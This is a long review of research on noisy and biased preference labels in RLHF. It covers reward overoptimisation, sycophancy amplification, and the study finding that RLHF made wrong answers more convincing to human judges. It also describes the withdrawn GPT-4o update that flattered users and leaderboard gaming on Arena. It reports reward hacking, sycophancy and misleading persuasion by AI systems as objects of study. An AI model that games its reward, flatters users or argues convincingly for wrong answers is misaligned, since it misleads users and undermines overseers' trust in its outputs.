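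Researchers disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the final system. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that also measures accuracy, strongly predict how well a reward model does at best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of models. The results may differ partly because accuracy and best-of-N depend only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them.

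### More noise, more weight on length

The reward model scored longer answers slightly higher even when trained on the original labels, and the correlation between length and score grew as Wu flipped more of the labels, up to 30%. A plausible reason is that length is easy to learn, so the model still learns it when the evidence for subtler qualities becomes weak.

Wu compares two different measures when reporting that the correlation between reward score and answer length rises from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order. The Pearson correlation with half the labels flipped is 0.15, almost unchanged. A rank correlation of 0.39 means that length accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank,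 so Wu's claim that a model trained on pure noise orders its scores by length is too strong. Still, the result suggests that a reward model trained on random labels may not score answers at random.

*PaTaRM* (2025) suggests that a little noise can help, because randomly flipping 10% to 20% of labels might stop a model from relying on superficial patterns. Wu's results suggest the opposite, at least for length.

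### Clear pairs and close pairs

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, reversing either the pairs with the largest margins, where the better answer was clearest, or those with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it. With the close pairs reversed, the smaller model picked a different winner from the clean model on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were reversed.

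If this is right, people's mistakes may do more damage than you would expect from their number, because people are probably least reliable when two answers are close, as the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tentatively suggested.

The result is surprising because reversing the label on a pair that splits raters 52 to 48 should make little difference, whereas reversing a clear pair teaches the model something badly wrong. Wu argues that reward models learn mostly from close pairs. A close pair does produce a larger correction than a clear pair the model already gets right, but a reversed clear pair should produce a larger correction than either.

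*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) compared evenly spread label flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs, and found that all three did about the same harm at the same overall error rate. This doesn't directly contradict Wu's finding, because Wu reversed every pair in the selected group, while the noise in this experiment never made the worse answer more likely to win than the better one. But Wu's finding needs to be repeated before developers rely on it.

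### The best of 64 answers

Wu used best-of-N sampling to test whether corrupted labels lead to worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. A "gold" judge then scored the selected answers.

With the original labels, selection raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50% picking the "best" of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with 50% of labels flipped, gave its picks higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew.

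Selecting the highest-scoring answers raises the average score even if the scores are random. If a program gave each answer a random number from a bell curve, the highest of 64 would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. So a developer can't learn anything about quality from a rise in the reward model's own score during selection, even though that score is the easiest one to monitor.

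The gold judge is the weakest part of the test because it was the same kind of reward model as the clean one, trained on the same unflipped labels. A corrupted model therefore loses points for disagreeing with the judge, even where the judge is wrong. The original labels were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers and raters had agreed on only about 63% of pairs, and Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong before any were flipped. If the true figure is 12.5%, flipping 16.3% of the labels brings the total wrong to about 25%.

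Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a more independent judge, a reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on human preferences. They used its labels to train much smaller reward models, and in one version they flipped 25% of the labels. They then picked the answer with the highest average score from five small models, out of as many as 12,500 answers. Choosing from more answers eventually lowered the judge's score for the chosen answers when 25% of the labels were flipped, but never did when the labels were clean.

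The 25% rate was chosen because human raters often disagree with each other in about a quarter of comparisons, but it probably overstates how many of their choices are wrong. If every rater makes independent mistakes at the same rate, 25% disagreement implies that only about 15% of choices are wrong.

### How much noise is too much?

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) is the usual source for the claim that reward models tolerate random flips in 30% to 40% of labels. Shen and colleagues tested four public datasets on models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. They call the datasets extremely noise invariant.

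That description is too favourable for the lower end of the range. Suppose a model's best accuracy was 70%. Keeping 78.9% of it would leave 55%, only 5 points better than guessing, while keeping 95.4% would leave 67%. The lowest figure came from Anthropic's data, which Wu also used, and from a 7-billion-parameter model, so a larger model isn't always more robust. Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as the noise increased, as the shrinkage formula implies.

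Gao and colleagues measured the trained policy instead of the reward model. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained a 770-million-parameter language model on its noisy choices with DPO. They then measured how often the language model's answers beat the ones it gave before DPO training.

When less than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong and did harm only when the labels were completely random. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices disagree with experts', which would put some real datasets near the point where extra errors do much more damage.

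Some later results look more encouraging because the papers define corruption differently. At 50% corruption, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half the labels with random ones. A random label is still correct about half the time, so only about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 84.3% to 75.7%, whereas Wu's models and the ordinary reward model in *PaTaRM* fell to chance at 50% corruption. When all the labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences* were random, accuracy dropped to 53.2%.

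The largest recent test is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then found the best result that each could achieve through best-of-N, with N as high as 8,192. The gain closely followed

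gain = a + b × √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants fitted to each set of results. For the two smaller models, they also tried labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 33.6% of them wrong. The gain still grew with M in the same way, though the formula fitted slightly less well, and Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

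This slow growth helps explain why random errors can seem to do little harm. If 33.6% of labels were flipped uniformly at random, 300,000 comparisons would be about as informative as 32,000 clean ones. In the simplest case, where a is zero, losing that much data would lower the best achievable gain by only about 9%.

These experiments are all broadly consistent with performance declining gradually up to about 30% random flips and collapsing as the rate approaches 50%. Wu disagrees with Shen and colleagues mainly about how to interpret this pattern. Shen and colleagues consider the method robust, while Wu sees damage that developers would fail to notice. Both interpretations are reasonable, because the model keeps most of its accuracy while the gaps between its scores shrink.

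### Why human error is different

Researchers still commonly use random flips to represent human error. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps a fixed proportion of labels to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory judgements. More data can fix random errors, but many human errors aren't random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the error rate varies between pairs. That variation alone needn't reverse any preference, as long as people still choose the better answer most of the time.

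Errors that point in the same direction are worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that if a shift in raters' judgement usually favours the same kind of answer, it can survive averaging even when each rater works independently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* makes a similar point about inconsistencies that depend on the conditions under which people are asked.

If 20% of a dataset's labels are wrong at random, a reward model that always recognised the better answer would match 80% of the labels in a test set with the same errors, and more training data would bring a real model closer to it. But if the wrong labels all favour confident answers with factual mistakes that the raters missed, a reward model that learned to favour such answers could match 100% of the test labels, while one that got the facts right would match only 80%. A developer who chose between these two models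 by their accuracy on the test labels would pick the worse one, and more data of the same kind would make the developer more confident in that choice.

Real datasets contain both random errors and errors that most raters share. Stiennon and colleagues got closer to the researchers' judgements by taking the majority of three raters, which wouldn't have worked if the raters had shared all their mistakes. Experiments that flip labels at random are therefore a fair guide to the effects of carelessness, but we can learn little from them about the effects of shared mistakes.

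### A bug found by reading the data

Software can also produce errors that aren't random. UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which an AI model, instead of human raters, scored and criticised chatbots' answers. According to *Helpful or Safe?*, the dataset is still widely used, and developers trained the open chatbots Zephyr-7B and Tülu 3 on it.

In 2023, staff at the data company Argilla sorted the examples by score and read some of the top ones. They found answers with the highest possible score, 10, alongside very negative written criticism. They reported the bug and found that it affected about 2,000 examples. It had given some of the worst answers badly wrong labels, which is different from labels being flipped evenly across the data.

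According to Argilla, the company stopped using the faulty overall score while it worked on a fix, and instead averaged separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. This switch changed the chosen answer in about 50% of cases. Wu writes that correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, but most of that change must have come from using a different measure of quality, and only part of it from the bug.

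Argilla released Notus 7B, a chatbot trained on the new labels, on 1 December 2023. It differed from Zephyr only in its preference data, yet the two scored almost the same on two common chatbot tests. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against Zephyr's 90.6%, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34. Either the new labels had little effect on the quality of the answers, or these tests couldn't detect the difference. Either way, a developer looking only at these scores would have had no reason to suspect a bug.

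## How training amplifies biases that raters share

Suppose a user wrongly tells a chatbot that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and asks whether that's right. One answer agrees with the user and another corrects them. Raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time because it sounds friendlier, although most would choose the correction if they knew the facts.

If a developer collects 100 comparisons of these two answers, the correction has roughly a one in ten chance of winning a majority. With 10,000 comparisons, that chance is practically zero. More data averages out random label flips, but it makes the reward model more likely to learn an error that raters share.

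With enough data, random rating errors average out, so a policy can't exploit them. But if raters share a bias toward a trait, such as agreeing with the user, responses with that trait score higher across many prompts, and training makes the policy produce it more often.

### From a small score gap to a large change in behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They start from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. For each prompt, it multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer y by a weight that depends on the answer's score:

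new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(λr(x,y)) / Z

Here Z is the average weight over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Let g be 1 for answers that agree with the false belief and 0 for the rest. The average of g is then the share of answers that agree. After training, this share is the old average of g × e^(λr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old share gives

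change in the share = Cov(g, e^(λr)) / Z

The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have above-average weights. So a trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the user and score 1.0, while the other 70% correct the user and score 0.5. With λ = 2, the weights are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72. The agreeing answers then have a total weight of 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 and the correcting answers 0.7 × 2.72 = 1.90, so the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to about 54%. With λ = 10, it would rise to more than 98%.

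Shapira and colleagues add that training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs at the start. This is true only when the optimization pressure, λ, is modest. If 1% of answers initially agree with a false belief, the same score gap raises that share to under 3% at λ = 2, but to 60% at λ = 10.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule but weights each answer by its rank instead of its score. If every agreeing answer scores above every correction, by any margin, the system returns a correction only when all N answers are corrections. A model that agrees 30% of the time would therefore agree 76% of the time under best-of-4.

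### How the raters' bias enters the scores

To connect the score gap to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction, and define

B = average of log[P(raters choose the agreeing answer) / P(raters choose the correction)]

If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, B equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. When B is positive, light training increases agreement.

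The table shows how a given bias would affect a model that initially agrees in 30% of its answers, assuming that all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another.

| Raters choose the agreeing answer | B | Agreement at λ = 1 | At λ = 2 | At λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | −0.24 | 25% | 21% | 4% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 35% | 41% | 83% |
| 62% | 0.49 | 41% | 53% | 98% |

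The largest single effect in Sharma and colleagues' analysis of rater choices would produce a preference of about 56%. Under strong optimization pressure during training, even a preference this small determines how the model usually answers.

Real answers vary in score, so the average can mislead. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 1 point above the corrections, but one in ten is so fawning that it scores 10 points below. The average gap is −0.1, so a developer who checked only average scores would expect training to reduce agreement, and very light training would. Stronger training (λ = 2), however, nearly eliminates the fawning answers and makes the other agreeing answers more common, which raises agreement from 30% to 74%.

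The link between B and the scores also weakens if raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive B still implies a positive gap if B is large enough relative to the model's errors. If the model's predicted win rates are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all win rates lie between 10% and 90%, B must exceed 0.22 for the guarantee to hold, a threshold that a 56% preference barely meets.

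### What public reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score agreement higher, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

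The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest. Training would reinforce a mistake on that large share of prompts. But the corrections scored higher on most prompts, where light training should make the chatbot more truthful.

The figure is approximate because the instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would rate the supportive answers higher even if agreement itself had no effect. A few prompts also have no correct answer, such as one where the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and guesses blue.

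The researchers then applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model measured the score gap and selected the answers, the prediction could have failed only if the two language models wrote very different answers or the averages were misleading.

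A version of that language model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than the original across all the prompts combined. The theorem doesn't fully explain this, because it treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, with a reward model fitted to unlimited data. In practice one network answers every prompt, so it might learn to agree more generally from the minority of prompts where agreeing increases the reward.

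Results from a commercial reward model are also mixed. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by showing it each answer inside a conversation where the user asks for the truth. Best-of-N sampling with this version produced more truthful answers than with the original. The reward model could apparently identify many of the truthful answers, but did not always score them highest.

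### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, without agreeing more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that the penalty that produces it is

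penalty = (1/λ) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, which closes the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. The method therefore prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there.

The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, which Shapira and colleagues warn is hard to build because an answer can support a belief through selective framing without endorsing it. If the detector missed a fifth of the agreeing answers, agreement would rise to about 37% at λ = 2, still well below 54%. At λ = 10, it would reach 93%, because the policy would produce mostly the kind of agreement that the detector misses.

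Developers would also need to know which beliefs are false, since the penalty applies only to those. They could check textbook facts, but a user's account of a quarrel would be much harder to verify. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one would.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Raters share many biases besides a preference for sycophancy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether training could make wrong answers in general harder for people to catch.

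In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter language model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

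The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, one with a reward model fitted to about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model fitted to earlier judges' ratings of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the judges in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

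| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, earlier judges' ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. For the run with Chatbot Arena data, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change in correctness as −1.8. The paper's abstract reports that judges accepted wrong answers 24.1% more often in the reading task and 18.3% in programming, though both figures are percentage points. The reading figure comes from the run based on earlier judges' ratings, and the increase with Chatbot Arena data was 23.5 points. In relative terms, judges accepted wrong answers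 1.5 to 1.6 times as often as before.

The judges used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become careless. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. But reading was hard for the judges from the start, when their error rate of 41% to 43% was only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

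Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on running their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the official ones.

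Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether each answer was correct. Accuracy improved, and judges accepted wrong answers much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing pages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it. They first reproduced the reading result for the Chatbot Arena reward without human judges. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then found that the trained model gave the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

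The cause was in the code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the text that was left. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

A reward model without access to the story has almost no way to score correct answers higher, so reward covaries with persuasive writing but hardly at all with correctness. By the covariance result, training therefore makes the writing more persuasive.

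Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the full stories, a newer language model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their own check doesn't quite support this. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original model or its instructions must also have contributed.

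*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that common training software often cuts long texts, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate judges who lack time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, since raters do skip text. But a hurried rater who checks one quotation still gives correct answers some advantage, and this reward model had no story to check quotations against. The original paper also presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning either restriction.

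The judges' decisions are still good evidence that optimising for plausibility makes wrong answers more convincing to people, but weak evidence that RLHF does this when a model can also earn reward by being right. Nobody has repeated the part with human judges, and Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three setups. In the programming setup, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger one, although its reward came from automatic tests instead of human comparisons.

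*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of an assistant's replies received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, but the replies also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true).

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

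As training optimises the reward model's score more strongly, the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off or falls. Researchers call this general pattern reward overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the pattern precisely. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the raters' place. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each small model and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the results fitted two curves:

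best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. At first the gold score rises almost in proportion to d, but the second term grows until it cancels the gains. For best-of-N, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

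Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also explain why random error alone wouldn't produce the fall. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and the noise has half the variance of quality. Then two thirds of any rise in score is real improvement, however high the score goes. The noise makes the improvement smaller but doesn't turn it into a decline. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the data, a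 policy may keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, gains grow with the square root of log M for M comparisons, and the useful KL divergence, or how far the policy should move, grows in proportion to log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore only about double that divergence.

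All these experiments treat the judge's verdicts as correct. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real labels can differ from what people want. In the muscle example, the gold model would favour agreement as the raters do, and its score could keep rising as the answers became less true. New raters can reveal ordinary overoptimisation, but not a bias they share with the original raters.

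Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't remove biases that raters share either. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b × d × log k to the final gold score. The new comparisons correct the reward model where it has drifted from the raters' preferences, but they come from raters with the same biases.

### Whether stronger raters would remove the effect

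Raters wouldn't need to be perfect for training to favour the truth. In the table of rater bias, training increases agreement when raters choose the agreeing answer 51% of the time and reduces it when they choose it 44% of the time. On a question like the one about muscle, a minute with a reliable source might be enough to stop most raters from choosing the agreeing answer, and strong optimisation would then favour the true one.

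Raters would need more skill or time to judge harder tasks. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, panels of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answers were correct, so patient enough raters could in principle have caught every mistake. Judging thousands of comparisons that carefully would be expensive. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their raters' skill or time, so we can't tell from their results how much of either would have been enough.

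A more capable policy could amplify raters' shared biases less or more. Chandna and colleagues' model earned more reward by getting more answers right, which a weaker model may be unable to do. But a stronger model may make errors that stronger raters miss. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, but they tested only those two sizes. They also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

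Expertise doesn't help if the raters have a stake in the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who write a prompt and then rate the replies will favour those that agree with them more than independent raters do, because they often hold the belief the prompt expresses. Nobody has tested this directly, but chatbot users who rate their own conversations are in that position.

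## What has happened in deployed chatbots

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The company had trained this version partly on users' ratings of replies in their own conversations. By 28 April it was withdrawing the version because the chatbot had started to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

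### A thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates. Several reward signals score each answer on whether it is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written principles and liked by users, and the weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down isn't a preference comparison, because it rates a single answer and usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

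OpenAI considers the thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The company believes that its combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the shift toward sycophancy.

A modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.4 points lower than the candid one's. If the main signal has 60%, it is 0.2 points higher. Under the formula for how training amplifies a score gap, with λ = 10, a model that initially flatters users 30% of the time would do so less than 1% of the time in the first case and 76%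 of the time in the second. These numbers are invented, and neither of OpenAI's two accounts gives the real weights.

### Why the tests favoured release

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the chatbot.

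Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before launch said this one's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The A/B test probably measured correctly whether users liked the new model, but the new training signal also rewarded user approval. Casper and colleagues had warned that this kind of test can repeat a mistake in the training data instead of revealing it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated flattering replies higher.

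OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and then restored the earlier model. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and to offer a choice of default personalities.

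OpenAI's published principles, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy at the time, but this was not enough to prevent it because training followed the reward signals.

### What one withdrawn update can establish

The episode is weak evidence about the thumbs data in particular. OpenAI changed its use of feedback, memory and fresher data in the same update, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. To isolate the effect of the thumbs data, the company would have to train the same model without it and compare the two. Neither account reports such a test, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

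The episode shows that a chatbot can win users' approval in testing and still behave in ways its developer doesn't want. A single case is enough to establish this, even without a control group. We can't estimate from it how often this happens, because companies have little reason to publish a post-mortem when flattery goes unnoticed.

### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Most companies keep their A/B results private. The largest public record of comparisons comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. According to Arena (2025), the site had evaluated more than 400 models and run over 300 pre-release evaluations by April 2025.

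Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and gives each chatbot a single score instead of scoring each answer. Unlike a simple win rate, this score accounts for the strength of a chatbot's opponents. Scores use the chess rating scale, on which a 100-point lead predicts winning about 64% of the time. Chatbots share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions the scores depend on: the votes must be a fair sample of each model's contests, chains of wins must be consistent, and enough contests must link the models to one another. The operators also have to decide which votes to count. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, removing repetitive prompts discards about 10% of votes, and since September 2025 a filter has dropped users whose voting looks arbitrary.

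### Separating style from substance

In 2024 the operators tried to remove the effect of presentation from the rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), named after the research group that ran the site, describes the method. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)

Here, s is a model's score with style held constant. Each z measures how much more of one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists) answer A has than answer B, and each c is that feature's effect on the vote, estimated from the data. Differences are relative, so 40 words against 20 is a large gap and 520 against 500 is a tiny one.

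Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If 1 represents a typical difference in length, the longer answer would win 56% of otherwise even contests. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length only | For formatting only | For both |
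|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the adjustment, three models that had shared sixth place ranked fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. This is good evidence that small models with polished answers had been ranking too high for anyone who cares mainly about content, but it doesn't show that the adjusted ranks are correct. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational, and that an answer which works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better, in which case the adjustment would attribute some of its quality to length. A randomised trial that presented the same content in two formats would separate the effect of format from that of content.

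LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emoji and emotional tone. The style-adjusted ranking is now the default for text, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. In August 2025, however, Arena went back to unadjusted scores for chatbots that search the web, because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

### A model made for the leaderboard

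In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Users were puzzled because the model they could download didn't seem that good. Meta had entered a different version. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests, added the downloadable version to the site, and tightened its rules.

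Singh and colleagues then found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site just before the release. They had collected records of 2 million contests among 243 models. Their main complaint is that a few companies could test many versions in secret and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the rankings.

Part of the gain from doing this is luck. To measure it, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would probably score about 20 points above its true level. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of comparisons, but that lead can move it past several others in the ranking.

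Real versions of a model differ, which raises the possible gain from testing several. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The paper's simulations are less helpful, because it reports in one place that testing ten versions gains about 100 points and in another that testing twenty gains about 50.

Singh and colleagues also criticize unequal access to Arena's data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, but did little for its performance on other tasks.

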